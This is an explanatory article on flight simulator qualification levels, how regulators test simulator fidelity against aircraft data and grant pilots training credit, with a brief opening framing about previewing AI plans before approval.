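# Flight simulator qualification levels: testing fidelity, granting training credit, and what follows for previews of AI plans

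## Simulators, qualification levels and training credit

A flight simulator is a machine on the ground in which pilots practise flying an aircraft. The most complete kind has a full-size copy of one aircraft type's cockpit on a moving platform and displays the view outside its windows. Airlines use simulators for training and for the tests that pilots must pass to earn or keep their qualifications. Aviation regulators compare each simulator with data from the real aircraft and assign it a level, which limits how much real flying it may replace.

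*Fidelity* is how closely a simulation reproduces a given aspect of the real thing, such as handling, sound or outside view. It has to be stated for each aspect, since a training device may copy the instruments exactly and have no motion at all. *Qualification* is the regulator's finding that a particular device meets the technical standard for a level. *Training credit* is permission to count simulator work towards a requirement that a pilot would otherwise meet in the aircraft.

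### What a simulator reproduces

A flight simulator is built around a computer model of the aircraft. When the pilot moves the controls, the computer works out how the aircraft would respond and adjusts the instruments, the outside view and the platform to match. The model has to cover the aircraft's behaviour on the runway as well as in the air. *Advanced Simulation* (1980), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule for airlines, required data on lift and drag close to the ground, and on how the landing gear compresses and the tyres grip at touchdown.

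The FAA required tests of how the controls feel in more advanced simulators. The forces in the controls had to be recorded and compared with measurements from the aeroplane in take-off, cruise and landing. The agency had left this requirement out of its first proposal because it did not know that an objective test of control feel existed. Commenters then showed that there was one.

In a real aircraft, the pilot feels the start of a turn before the view outside changes. The 1980 rule therefore required the simulator's platform to move before the picture did, and both to respond no earlier than the real aeroplane would and no more than 150 milliseconds later. A simulator that responds too early or too late gives the pilot false cues, which the FAA thought could make the training less effective. The simulator also reproduces the sounds of rain, the engines and, if the pilot lands harder than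 the landing gear could bear, a crash.

The first argument for moving training into such a simulator was safety. Between 1962 and 1980, US airlines had 67 accidents during training flights, six of them fatal. An instructor in a real aircraft also cannot safely show a trainee a burst tyre on landing or a sudden shift of wind near the runway. The FAA concluded from accident statistics that crews had accidents mostly because they mishandled an abnormal situation, and seldom because they could not control the aeroplane, so the exercises that were too dangerous to fly were among those most worth practising. The agency also estimated that full use of advanced simulators would save airlines about 73 million gallons of fuel a year, worth over $67 million at the time, and a further $25 million in operating costs.

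### The ladder of devices

Full simulators are expensive, and pilots can learn much of what they need without one, so regulators also recognise a range of simpler devices. The term *flight simulation training device* (FSTD) is broader in Europe than in the US. In the US, it covers only the full flight simulator and the flight training device, according to the federal definitions that CustomsMobile reproduces. The FAA's *Aviation Training Device Credit for Pilot Certification* places a third class, the aviation training device, outside the FSTD qualification rules, though pilots can still earn some credit in it. The FAA divides that class into basic and advanced devices. In Europe, the term covers four classes, down to the basic instrument trainer, according to *flight simulation training device, synthetic flight trainer*, an entry in the Estonian dictionary portal Sõnaveeb.

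| Region | Device | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| US | Aviation training device, basic or advanced | Instruments and controls for practising procedures |
| US | Flight training device (FTD), Levels 4 to 7 | A closer replica of an aircraft's panels and controls, usually without motion |
| US | Full flight simulator (FFS), Level A | A full-size cockpit of a specific aircraft, motion in at least three axes and an outside view |
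| US | FFS, Level B | Behaviour near and on the ground, good enough for landing practice |
| US | FFS, Level C | Six-axis motion, wind shear, wet and icy runways, and weather at dusk and night |
| US | FFS, Level D | Daylight scenes, buffeting, realistic sound levels and fuller aerodynamic modelling |
| EU | Basic instrument training device (BITD) | A simple pilot's station for learning to fly on instruments |
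| EU | Flight and navigation procedures trainer (FNPT) | A realistic flight deck environment for navigation and procedures |
| EU | FTD | A replica of a particular aircraft's flight deck and systems, without required motion |
| EU | FFS, Levels A to D | Motion and an outside view, with fidelity rising from A to D |

The features shown for US Levels B, C and D are the ones the FAA used when it first defined those levels in 1980. Each full flight simulator level includes everything required of the level below. Europe currently uses this arrangement too, but under rules adopted in 2026, the EU will describe new devices feature by feature from 30 April 2028, according to *Flight Simulation Training Devices (FSTD)* from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

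### Qualifying the device and approving the programme

An airline needs the FAA's approval to train with a simulator, even one already certified at Level D. The FAA has long assigned certification and training approval to different people. Under its *Airplane Simulator Qualification* (1991), a specialist tests the simulator and the manager of the national simulator programme certifies its level. The inspector who oversees the airline then decides whether the airline may use that simulator in its training programme. An airline that rents time on a simulator already qualified for the aircraft type needs only the inspector's approval.

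The current regulation keeps both decisions and links them at the application stage. Under the eCFR's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use*, the *sponsor*, the company responsible for the device, asks the FAA to evaluate it at a specific level and at the same time asks the authority that approves its training programme to send a letter of concurrence. If the device passes, the FAA issues a Statement of Qualification, which the sponsor must display in or beside the device or make available on a screen there.

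A second decision is needed because the simulator is only one part of the training. The 1980 rule required instructors to have at least a year's experience with the airline, stay familiar with its ordinary flights and receive four hours' training every year, some of it on the simulator's limitations. The FAA observed that the most sophisticated simulator is of little value without a good instructor. Its companion guidance, *Aircraft Simulator and Visual System Evaluation and Approval* (1980), treated the simulator's level as setting the maximum credit. The credit an airline actually received depended on its training programme and on how the simulator performed in its evaluations.

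The trainee's prior experience matters too. The FAA's *Aircraft Flight Simulator Use in Pilot Training, Testing, and Checking* (1996) concluded that skills transfer effectively to the aircraft when a student with the necessary prior experience uses a qualified device in an approved programme. The device's level meets only one of these three conditions.

### Early credit and the 1973 rule

US regulators gave credit for simulator use before qualification levels existed. In 1954, before the FAA was created, US rules began to let airline pilots perform all but four manoeuvres of their regular proficiency check in a simulator. These early simulators showed no view outside the cockpit. Visual systems reached the market in the late 1960s, and airlines then petitioned the FAA for more credit.

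The FAA responded in December 1973 with *Flight Training and Flight Checking Requirements*, which let pilots take the whole proficiency check in a simulator with an outside view if they also made two landings in the real aeroplane. The FAA kept the landings because simulators could not yet reproduce them well enough. For a pilot seeking an airline transport certificate, that year's changes cut training in the aeroplane to about an hour and a half.

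The rule was based on a trial in which eight airlines were allowed to teach one hard manoeuvre mainly in simulators: handling the loss of an engine during take-off, just after the pilot is committed to flying. They trained 715 pilots in simulators with an outside view, 376 in simulators without one, and seven in an aeroplane at altitude. Each pilot then had to perform the manoeuvre in the aeroplane during a flight check. Of the 1,098 pilots, 54 (4.9%) failed, which the FAA took as confirmation that the learning had carried over to the aeroplane.

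The trial rightly tested pilots in the real aircraft. But its comparison group had only seven pilots, far too few to show whether simulator training was better or worse than the method it replaced. The FAA simply judged the overall failure rate of 4.9% acceptable. It also examined separately 204 pilots who were in initial training or moving to an aeroplane with its engines in a different place, and 7.8% of them failed. Partly for that reason, the agency required a simulator with an outside view for this manoeuvre, with some exceptions, even though training had also succeeded without one.

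### The Advanced Simulation Plan of 1980

From 1978, pilots could also keep up their recent landing experience in simulators that the FAA had approved for landings. Two years later, the Advanced Simulation Plan turned these separate permissions into a staged system that gave more credit for better simulators.

Phase I largely confirmed the landing programme. Phase II let experienced pilots train and qualify in the simulator when they moved to another aeroplane of the same group or rose from copilot to captain. Copilots needed at least 500 hours as second in command to be promoted on an aeroplane they already knew, and at least 2,500 to be promoted on one they had never flown. Phase III allowed nearly all flight training and checking to be done in the simulator. This included training pilots with far less experience, so the FAA insisted on high fidelity. The main exceptions, still done in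 the aeroplane, were a check on an ordinary airline flight and a period of supervised flying.

A temporary Phase IIA gave Phase II credit for three and a half years to simulators that met only the Phase I standard. The airline had to commit to upgrading its simulators, and to make up for the lower standard, a new captain needed 25 flight hours and five landings under supervision. If the airline failed to upgrade even one simulator as promised, it lost Phase IIA credit for all of them. The FAA reasoned that such an airline would have kept the savings without delivering the better training they were meant to fund.

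The evidence for the plan was uneven. The FAA cited its landing programme, which it considered a success, and two operational studies, which had helped to show that pilots could complete the existing training for a new aeroplane or a promotion in simulators less advanced than the plan required. This is a reasonable argument for Phase II, because a better device should do at least as well. It is much weaker support for Phase III, which covered less experienced pilots and relied on technology that the FAA expected to become available within five years. The FAA also cited the Moon landings, because the astronauts had never flown their craft there before. But Apollo crews were few and highly selected, so it is hard to see what their success implies for a new airline copilot.

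One commenter objected that the plan increased the use of simulators without showing that safety would not suffer. The FAA cited the safety benefits it expected, the studies, and a list of supporters that included the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. It also said the commenter had offered no data showing harm, which put part of the burden of proof on the critic. Another objection was that pilots grow complacent in a machine that cannot crash. The agency answered that professional pride and an employer's scrutiny can matter more than the pressure of real flight. That may be true, but the agency cited no measurements.

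The FAA, then, had decent evidence for the lower steps of its plan and an informed guess about the top one, and the plan's structure makes sense given that difference. It held back wide credit for newcomers until simulators improved, and it used supervised flying as a check on simulator training. The agency extended credit later as experience built up. In *Advanced Simulation Plan Revisions* (1995), the FAA cited 13 years of use and the strict standards for the devices when it proposed to let new copilots do their initial training at what had been Phase II. The proposal still required prior experience and at least four supervised take-offs and landings.

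### From phases to levels, and Part 60

By 1991 airlines had stopped upgrading in phases and were buying the simulators they needed, so the FAA renamed the grades. The older visual simulator became Level A, and Phases I, II and III became Levels B, C and D. The FAA reclassified simulators without an outside view as Level 6 training devices.

The technical requirements were partly in the rules for large airlines and partly in advisory circulars. Other operators needed individual exemptions to use simulators in the same way, and a growing number of these exemptions had slightly different conditions. In October 2006 the FAA gathered the requirements into a new Part 60 of its regulations, which took effect a year later. It described credit as generally "directly proportional" to a device's level, up to 100% of required training and testing for some pilots. One commenter asked for statistics proving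 that simulator training had reduced accidents. The FAA answered that the rule only set the requirements for qualifying simulators and did not oblige anyone to use them.

Several commenters also wanted US standards to match those abroad. The common reference is Doc 9625 of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. CustomsMobile's copy of Part 60 lists its full title as *Manual of Criteria for the Qualification of Flight Simulation Training Devices*. In 2006 the FAA adopted the international standards that fell within the scope of its proposal and left the rest for later revisions.

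A similar decision now arises for artificial intelligence. A *plan preview* is a simulated run of an AI system's proposed plan. Whoever must approve the plan sees the preview before the system carries out the plan, and must decide how much to rely on it.

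## Matching training credit to a level

Before any pilot trains in a flight simulator, regulators decide how far to rely on it. Their rules take three forms. Some list the tasks a pilot may perform in a device of a given level. Others cap the simulator hours that count towards a licence. A few let an experienced pilot complete a whole course without flying the aircraft.

### Credit by task

The FAA's task list for aeroplane simulators is Table A1B of Part 60, which the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, reproduces. It has 48 rows, running from preflight inspection to parking, and a column for each of Levels A to D. An X means that a simulator must be able to perform the task to qualify at that level. An R means that the simulator may qualify for the task only for continuing training, the regular practice of pilots who are already qualified. An A marks a task that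 the FAA may examine if the device simulates the relevant system and the system works. The main entries come out as follows:

| Task | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | No | Continuing training only | Yes | Yes |
| Normal and crosswind take-off | No | Continuing training only | Yes | Yes |
| Landings, including with a failed engine or unusual flap setting | No | Continuing training only | Yes | Yes |
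| Rejected landing (breaking off and climbing away) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engine failure during take-off | If simulated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rejected take-off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instrument approaches and holding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System faults, fire, loss of cabin pressure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full stall and recovery from upsets | No | No | Yes, with conditions | Yes, with conditions |

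In 37 of the table's 48 rows, all four levels have an X, so a Level A simulator is enough for most instrument flying and nearly every emergency drill. It gets no credit in seven rows, which cover taxiing, normal take-off and five kinds of landing. These are much the same tasks that, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the FAA kept in the aircraft when it first widened simulator use. Better simulators have since replaced the aircraft for these tasks, but a simulator's level still determines whether it is adequate for them.

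The fit is not perfect, because Level A has full credit for a rejected take-off, which happens entirely on the runway. Perhaps the exercise is mainly about deciding quickly and following a procedure, and requires less fine handling, but the table includes no explanations.

Level B's partial credit for landings makes sense because a simulator can be good enough to maintain a skill but not to teach it. A pilot who regularly lands the real aeroplane knows how it should feel and can discount small errors in the simulator. A newcomer lacks that experience and may learn the errors along with the skill.

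Levels C and D differ in technical standard but have identical entries in every row of the table, so an operator who pays for Level D gains no extra tasks among those listed here.

Credit also depends on the individual simulator. Its Statement of Qualification lists the tasks it is qualified for, although evaluators need not see every one performed. If a component breaks, the instructor or examiner has to judge whether a particular exercise needs it, so a simulator may at times be usable for fewer tasks than its statement lists.

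US rules make the pilot responsible for completing any required tasks that a simulator check leaves out. The captain of an aircraft that needs two pilots must pass regular proficiency checks, and outside the airlines can take them in a simulator at a training centre certified under Part 142 of the regulations. Under the eCFR's text of § 61.58, if that simulator is not approved for a required manoeuvre, the centre must record the omission, and the pilot must demonstrate the manoeuvre in an aircraft or a suitable simulator before acting as captain.

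Circling approaches and landings have their own rules. In a circling approach, the pilot descends towards an airport on instruments and then manoeuvres by eye to line up with a runway. If the simulator cannot support this, the pilot's record must state "Proficiency in circling approaches not demonstrated", and the pilot may not fly such approaches as captain in poor weather until someone has checked their proficiency. If the simulator is not approved for landings, the pilot must already be rated on the aeroplane it simulates and have made at least three take-offs and three landings in that aeroplane within the previous 90 days. These rules are sensible because they let pilots use an incomplete simulator without treating a pass in it as proof of skills it cannot test.

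### What remains in the aircraft after Level D

For airlines, a separate rule gives simulator levels broader permissions. The current text, in CustomsMobile's *Appendix H to Part 121*, lets pilots use a Level B simulator to keep up their recent take-off and landing experience, train for night take-offs and landings, and make the landings in a proficiency check. The proficiency-check permission excludes operations with an enhanced flight vision system, which shows the pilot an image of the runway when the natural view is poor. The appendix does not repeat the task table's restriction to continuing training.

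Levels C and D again share one list, and it is far longer. A pilot may use either for all the flight training and checking that the airline rules require, apart from three items, and for the practical test for an airline transport pilot certificate. The exceptions are:

- the visual inspection of the aeroplane's exterior and interior;
- the line check, in which an examiner watches the pilot on an ordinary airline flight;
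- operating experience, a period of supervised airline flying, together with the further flying that consolidates what the pilot has learned.

A simulator has a cockpit but no wings, wheels or cabin to walk around, so Table A1B limits the preflight inspection in a simulator to the flight deck. More accurate motion or handling would not change this. A photograph or a cheap mock-up might teach part of the task, but the airline pilot still has to look at an actual aeroplane.

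The other two exceptions mostly concern ordinary flying. Pilots practise engine failures and fires in the simulator, then go to the aeroplane for ordinary flights. In a simulator, an instructor has chosen the weather, the traffic and the faults, and the crew knows that something is likely to go wrong. An airline flight has unplanned delays and distractions, and long stretches in which nothing happens. It also shows whether the pilot can do the whole job, which passing separate exercises does not.

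To ease the move from simulator to airline flying, the FAA requires an airline that trains at Level C or D to give each crew at least four hours of *line-oriented flight training*, in which the crew flies realistic trips in the simulator. One trip must follow only normal procedures, from leaving the gate at one airport to arriving at another. A second must include suitable faults and emergencies. The airline must still provide the supervised flights afterwards.

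Regulators also forbid using the real aircraft for some exercises. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/781* (2026) contains the training tables that will apply from 30 April 2028. Under these tables, pilots training for airliners and complex high-performance aeroplanes may not use the real aeroplane to practise handling an engine failure in the seconds after the pilot is committed to take-off, wind shear near the ground, a collision-avoidance alert, or a landing with a jammed stabiliser, the surface that balances the aeroplane in pitch.

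### Credit by the hour

Airline pilots mostly earn credit by task. For private flying, where students use simpler devices and have less experience, regulators more often limit how many hours in the device count towards the legal minimum.

| Qualification | Hours required | Device | Most that can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| US private pilot certificate, aeroplane | 40 flight hours | Redbird aviation training device | 2.5 hours |
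| US private pilot certificate, aeroplane | 40 flight hours | Full flight simulator or FTD | 2.5 hours, or 5 at a Part 142 centre |
| US instrument rating | 40 instrument hours | Basic aviation training device | 10 hours |
| US instrument rating | 40 instrument hours | Advanced aviation training device | 20 hours |
| US instrument rating | 40 instrument hours | Full flight simulator or FTD | 20 hours, or 30 under Part 142 |
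| EU private helicopter licence, current rule | 45 hours' instruction | FNPT or full flight simulator | 5 hours |
| EU private helicopter licence, from 30 April 2028 | 45 hours' instruction | Any FSTD | 5 hours, or 10 with conditions |

eCFR's *§ 61.109 Aeronautical experience* limits how much time in full simulators and flight training devices counts toward the private certificate. It does not mention the simpler aviation training devices, which earn credit through letters that the FAA issues to their manufacturers. In Redbird's *can the 3 hours of instrument time required for ppl be done*, one manufacturer says its letter allows 2.5 hours. CFI Notebook's *Instrument Rating Aeronautical Experience Checklist*, a form for flight instructors, sets out the regulation's limits for the instrument rating. A pilot who uses several kinds of device can normally credit no more than 20 hours in total.

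An advanced training device can thus replace half the instrument time for one qualification and about 6% of the flight time for another. The shares differ because the two qualifications require different skills. A pilot learning to fly on instruments has to ignore the view outside and work from the panel, which a simple device can reproduce well. Someone learning to fly for the first time has to judge height, speed and distance by eye and feel the aircraft respond. When the FAA raised the instrument limits in 2016, it said that the lack of outside references in a training device forces the pilot to attend fully to the instruments. It also stopped requiring pilots to wear a view-blocking hood in the device, because an instructor can set the screen to show cloud.

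Flight schools with FAA-approved instrument courses have percentage limits instead. The course must include 35 hours of training, of which a basic device can supply up to 25% (8.75 hours) and an advanced one up to 40% (14 hours). All devices together, including full simulators, can supply no more than half.

In Europe, EASA's *FCL.205.H PPL(H)* currently allows student private helicopter pilots to spend up to 5 of their 45 training hours in a simulator. The new rule raises that limit to 10 hours if at least 5 are in a device representing the helicopter type used for the final test, and if the school has shown its regulator that the device suits the training programme. The student still needs 35 hours in that type of helicopter, so 10 simulator hours would fill the rest of the 45.

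For a pilot adding a new helicopter type, EASA's guidance instead sets a minimum number of hours in the aircraft. *FCL.700 Circumstances in which class or type ratings are required* recommends at least 5 hours' training for a pilot's first rating on a single-engine piston helicopter, 8 for a multi-engine one flown by a single pilot, and 10 for most first ratings on a helicopter that needs two pilots. If the school uses devices below a full flight simulator, at least 4 hours of each course should be in the helicopter. The extra hours in the longer courses therefore come from the device. That seems reasonable if a complex helicopter mainly adds systems and procedures to learn, but less so if it is also harder to handle.

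Regulators can also grant training credit without capping simulator hours. A private pilot seeking the EU's basic instrument rating may complete the training modules in aeroplanes, simulators or both, with no maximum number of simulator hours, according to the consolidated regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026). The pilot must have some training in the aeroplane used for the test and take the test in an aeroplane. This approach relies more on the result of the training than on where the hours were spent. It works only if the flight test is demanding enough to catch what the simulator failed to teach, an assumption that a cap on hours does not require.

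### Zero flight time training

The largest grant of credit is *zero flight time training*. Airline pilots need a separate qualification, a *type rating*, for each type of airliner. On a zero flight time course, a pilot trains for the rating entirely in a full flight simulator.

Europe reserves these courses for pilots with experience, and asks for more of it when the simulator is less advanced. The current rule is point FCL.730.A, in EASA's *Experience requirements and prerequisites for the issue of class or type ratings*:

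| Simulator used | Experience required |
|---|---|
| Level C | 1,500 flight hours or 250 route sectors |
| Level D | 500 flight hours or 100 route sectors |

A route sector is one flight from a departure airport to a destination. The experience has to come from jet airliners or larger turboprops that need two pilots. A pilot changing between turboprops and jets needs additional simulator training, though the rule does not set an amount.

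A pilot with 800 hours and 120 sectors on a suitable jet has enough of either to take a course in a Level D simulator, but would need another 700 hours or another 130 sectors to take one in a Level C simulator. An airline that has only a Level C simulator must therefore find a Level D one elsewhere, give the pilot some training in the aeroplane, or wait.

A pilot needs to meet only one of the two figures, so the kind of flying matters. On flights averaging an hour and a half, a pilot reaches 250 sectors after 375 hours, a quarter of the hours the other route requires. On eight-hour flights, a pilot reaches 1,500 hours after about 188 sectors. Counting sectors favours short-haul pilots, who have made more take-offs and landings. There is a good case for this, because those tasks separate the lower simulator levels in the US table, but the rule treats the two kinds of experience as interchangeable.

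A pilot training for a first airliner lacks the experience required to take such a course. Even an experienced pilot who has gained the new rating may have to fly under an instructor's supervision for a set number of hours, if the approved training data for the aircraft type require it. Under an older European rule, *Appendix 1 to JAR-FCL 1.261(c)(2)*, the rating was also valid only at the airline involved until the pilot had finished the supervised flying. That rule came from the Joint Aviation Authorities, the association of European regulators that preceded EASA.

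The US has a similar arrangement for the test but draws the line elsewhere. Under eCFR's *§ 61.64 Use of a flight simulator and flight training device*, a pilot can take the whole practical test for a jet type rating in a simulator of Level C or higher, apart from the preflight inspection. The pilot must meet one of five conditions:

- an unrestricted rating on another jet of the same class;
- 1,000 hours in two different jets of that class;
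- a military appointment as pilot in command of such a jet;
- 500 hours in the same type of aeroplane;
- 2,000 flight hours in total, including 500 in turbine-powered aeroplanes of the same class.

The pilot in the European example would probably meet the first condition and could take the test at Level C. The two regulators considered much the same technology and experience but reached different conclusions.

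US pilots who meet none of the conditions have two options. They can perform five items of the test in an aircraft: the preflight inspection, a normal take-off, an instrument approach, a missed approach and a normal landing. Or they can take a restricted rating as soon as they pass the simulator test, which bars them from serving as captain on that aircraft type until they have flown it for 25 hours in the captain's role while a fully qualified captain observes.

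### The pilot, the instructor and the programme

Training credit depends on the simulator's level together with the other conditions. In a 2005 letter, *Training and Checking Permitted in a Level C Simulator*, the FAA answered an airline's question by saying that the agency had to decide case by case what a pilot could do at Level C.

The letter used invented pilots as examples. One was a copilot on the Boeing 757 and 767 who had 2,400 hours and wanted to become captain of a DC-10. The 2,500-hour minimum from 1980 still applied to training entirely at Level C, so this pilot had to fly another 100 hours first. Another had been a copilot on the DC-10 and MD-11, had then been out of work for five years, and was joining a new airline as copilot of a Boeing 757. That pilot could do all the training in the simulator, because a move to the same seat in a similar aeroplane had no minimum hours and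 did not require the pilot to be flying at the time.

A captain carries more responsibility, so it was reasonable to ask more of the first pilot. Even so, the rule counted a shortfall of 100 hours but not a five-year gap, because an experience threshold covers only the factors its author thought to include.

Appendix H no longer contains these thresholds. Its current conditions apply to the airline's programme and staff. Instructors must still meet the 1980 requirements for experience and annual training, and must take part in or observe regular airline flying in the aeroplane type they teach. This recent experience gives them a standard for judging the simulator, and may help them notice when a trainee has learned a habit that works only there. The airline must also explain how it will combine full simulators with simpler devices.

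The rules for private pilots follow the same principle. Simulator time counts for up to 2.5 hours towards the private certificate in ordinary training and up to 5 in a course at a Part 142 centre, although the machine may be identical. The additional credit reflects the FAA's confidence in the school. Instrument time in an aviation training device counts only if an authorised instructor is present.

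### Where the numbers come from

There is little evidence for these numbers. The best-documented case is the FAA's decision in 2016 to let up to 20 hours in an advanced training device count towards the instrument rating. For years the agency had set such limits in letters to manufacturers. A 2009 regulation fixed the maximum at 10 hours, but the FAA went on issuing letters that allowed more. In January 2014 it concluded that a letter could not override a regulation, and it gave schools and pilots a year to adjust. It then set about raising the limit, partly to bring the regulation closer to what it had long permitted.

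The FAA's first attempt was a fast-track rule that it had to withdraw if anyone objected, and two of the 20 commenters did. It tried again in 2015 with an ordinary proposal and specifically asked for data or research on whether the devices improved training and safety. Of the 60 comments, 57 were in favour, many from pilots and instructors who had used the devices. Two commenters estimated that an hour in a simulator with an instructor cost about $100, compared with $200 or more in an aircraft, so ten more hours of credit would save a student around $1,000.

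Only two comments answered the request for research. One cited a 2007 doctoral dissertation by Kearns, which compared three groups of 12 people. One group had hands-on practice in a computer-based course, another watched a video of a simulated flight and imagined being the pilot, and the third had no training. Both kinds of practice improved the pilots' awareness of their situation, with no difference between them, and neither had a significant effect on mental workload. As the FAA recognised, the study did not compare simulator training with training in an aircraft. If anything, it raises the question of how much the device itself contributed.

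The other comment cited a 1998 US Air Force review by Thomas Carretta and Ronald Dunlap, *Transfer of Training Effectiveness in Flight Simulation*. They found 67 publications on simulator training, of which only 13 dealt directly with whether skills carried over to the aircraft. The FAA decided that the review offered its position limited but not significant support, partly because it was old and gave few details about the simulators involved. The agency suggested that studies of modern devices might reach different conclusions. That possibility is a reason to run the studies, but it does not establish whether the limit should be 10, 20 or 30 hours.

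In the end the FAA relied on its experience from more than 30 years of overseeing simulators and over 10 years of approving aviation training devices. That experience deserves some weight, because an agency that had allowed generous credit for years might well have noticed if instrument students were arriving at their flight tests unprepared. But choosing between limits of 10 and 20 hours called for a comparison of pilots who had trained in a device for each length of time, and the FAA did not publish one. Its experience supports the view that the devices are useful, but it is much weaker evidence for the exact limit.

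Neither the US private pilot regulation nor the EU helicopter rules give reasons for their hour limits. The European Commission justifies its 2026 changes by citing international guidance and advances in simulator technology, but it does not say why a helicopter student's maximum should be 10 hours.

The rule gives no reason for its zero flight time training thresholds, but the same four numbers were already in the Joint Aviation Authorities' requirements. When the EU took over pilot licensing, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1178/2011* (2011) said that its drafters should consider what those authorities had agreed, and the numbers probably entered EU law that way. Jordan's aviation regulator, CARC, also uses them in its *approval of airplane zft type rating training courses*. Such wide use shows that regulators find the figures workable, but it doesn't independently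 confirm them if the regulators copied them from one another.

It is reasonable to require more experience for a less faithful simulator, because a more experienced pilot can better cope with what the simulator gets wrong. Level C requires three times as many hours as Level D, or two and a half times as many sectors, but nothing in the rule connects those ratios to a measured difference between the simulators or between the pilots who trained in them.

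## Testing a simulator against aircraft data

A simulator's training credit depends on its qualification level, which is based on much more measurement than the credit limits are. For Level D, the sponsor has to run around 100 tests, most of which compare the simulator with the real aircraft. Pilots also fly the simulator and judge it. Part 60, in the eCFR, covers the whole procedure, from the first measurements in flight to the retests that continue as long as the simulator stays in service.

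### Collecting data from the aircraft

The process starts with *validation data*, the measurements or accepted substitutes that the sponsor and the FAA compare the simulator with. These data must include the manufacturer's flight test data. If the aircraft has since changed in a way that matters for training, the sponsor must add data on the change. Other organisations can contribute measurements if they follow a proper flight test plan.

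The plan has to cover each manoeuvre, the test pilot's control movements, the weather, the aircraft's weight and balance, and anything else needed to recreate the flight in the simulator. Without these details, nobody could tell whether a mismatch came from a poor model or from different conditions. For example, the FAA suggests measuring how the ground affects the airflow around an aircraft by flying level over the runway with the wheels at heights of about 10%, 30%, 50% and 150% of the wingspan. At the highest of these, the effect has gone. For an airliner with a 36-metre wingspan, the wheels are no more than 3.6 metres above the runway on the lowest pass.

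The data must reach the FAA unaltered, except for corrections of known calibration errors, which must be explained. The agency has refused data from inexperienced suppliers who recorded irrelevant measurements, mislabelled their data or left out the starting conditions.

Sponsors of Level A and B simulators, but not Level D, can use cheaper methods for many tests, such as a stopwatch, runway markers, a hand-held force gauge and synchronised video of the instruments. The FAA allows this because experienced manufacturers' predictions for Level A and B simulators have increasingly agreed with later flight data.

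Even good data describe only the aircraft that was tested, usually the first version with its original engines. If an airline's engines have a thrust rating at least 5% above the highest already tested, or at least 15% below the lowest, the sponsor needs new flight data for selected tests. The FAA waives this requirement for a higher rating if flight tests have confirmed that the increase doesn't change the aircraft's flight characteristics. For smaller differences, the sponsor can use the existing flight data with a new throttle calibration. A simulator can therefore match its data perfectly and still differ a little from the aircraft its pilots will fly.

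### The test guide and its tolerances

The sponsor puts the evidence into a *qualification test guide*. For each test, the guide lists the purpose, starting conditions, step-by-step instructions, tolerance and source of the aircraft data, including the page number. It also includes the simulator's result, dated and laid out for easy comparison with the aircraft's. An evaluator can then trace any claimed match to a particular flight.

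Sponsors may run the tests at the simulator manufacturer's factory, but they must repeat at least a third of them at the training site. This should reveal many faults caused by shipping and reassembly, though it could miss a fault that affects only the tests that aren't repeated. Level C and D simulators must have a program that runs the tests automatically. It must also be possible to run each test by hand, presumably so that evaluators can check for themselves how the simulator responds to a pilot.

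Simpler devices may face much less testing. In a 2014 edition of the FAA's *Qualification Performance Standards for Airplane Flight Training Devices*, a Level 4 device needed no objective tests or test guide.

The full simulator's tests and tolerances appear in a table in the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016). These are typical limits for Level D:

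| Test | Largest permitted difference from the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Normal take-off | 3 knots of airspeed, 1.5° of pitch, 1.5° of angle of attack, 20 feet of height |
| Engine failure during take-off | The same, plus 2° of roll, 2° of sideslip and 3° of heading |
| Normal climb | 3 knots of airspeed; 100 feet a minute or 5% of the climb rate |
| Roll response | 2° a second or 10% of the roll rate |
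| Normal landing | 3 knots of airspeed, 1.5° of pitch, 1.5° of angle of attack; 10 feet or 10% of height |
| Stopping from high speed with wheel brakes on a dry runway | 1.5 seconds or 5% of the time; 5% of the distance if over 4,000 feet |
| Cockpit sound | 5 decibels in each narrow band of frequencies |
| Delay in response | 100 milliseconds for motion and instruments, 120 for the outside view |

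Angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and sideslip is the angle at which the aircraft moves sideways through it. For aircraft whose controls connect directly to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail, several of these tests also limit the error in the force the pilot feels.

The FAA allows tolerances because both the mathematical models and the flight measurements are inexact. Where the table gives two tolerances for the same quantity, the sponsor can normally use the looser one. For roll rate, the tolerances are 2° a second and 10%. If the aircraft rolls at 10° a second, the fixed limit is looser and allows an error of 20%. At 30° a second, the percentage is looser and allows an error of 3° a second. Slow responses can therefore be proportionally less accurate than fast ones.

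The limit on delay covers only the delay that the simulator adds. A modern airliner's flight computers take time to react to the pilot, and the tester subtracts that time from the total. If the outside view responds 190 milliseconds after the pilot moves the controls, and the aircraft's own computers take 80 milliseconds, the simulator has added 110 milliseconds and passes. Identical tests of a simulator that updates 60 times a second can give results almost 17 milliseconds apart, depending on timing, so a simulator close to the limit might pass on one run and fail on the next.

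Evaluators have some discretion too. A simulator fails a test only when its result falls clearly outside the tolerance, and if there is a problem, the evaluators can repeat the test or let the sponsor amend the guide. Flight recordings are often noisy, so a strict rule would sometimes reject good simulators, but discretion makes a pass depend partly on who is judging.

The tests also cover only some flight conditions. The crosswind take-off test requires data recorded in a wind at least 60% as strong as the figure in the aircraft's performance data. If that figure is 30 knots, data recorded in 18 knots is enough, and the model has to extrapolate to stronger winds. Once the wing passes its stall angle, numerical tolerances no longer apply, and the simulator only has to follow the correct trend.

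### A worked test of control feel

One of the most detailed tests measures how the controls feel. The tester moves the control column a quarter to half of the way to its limit, releases it, and records how it returns to neutral. In many aircraft, the column swings past neutral and back a few times before it settles.

The first measurement, P0, is the time from release until the column first crosses neutral. P1 is the length of the next full cycle, P2 the one after that, and so on. The tolerance for each is:

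±10(n + 1)% of the aircraft's value for Pn, or ±0.05 seconds if that is larger.

This gives 10% for P0, 20% for P1 and 30% for P2. Suppose the aircraft's P0 is 0.50 seconds and its P1 is 0.80 seconds:

| Measurement | Aircraft | Allowed range | Simulator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0, time to first crossing | 0.50 s | 0.45 to 0.55 s | 0.54 s | Pass |
| P1, next full cycle | 0.80 s | 0.64 to 0.96 s | 0.98 s | Fail |

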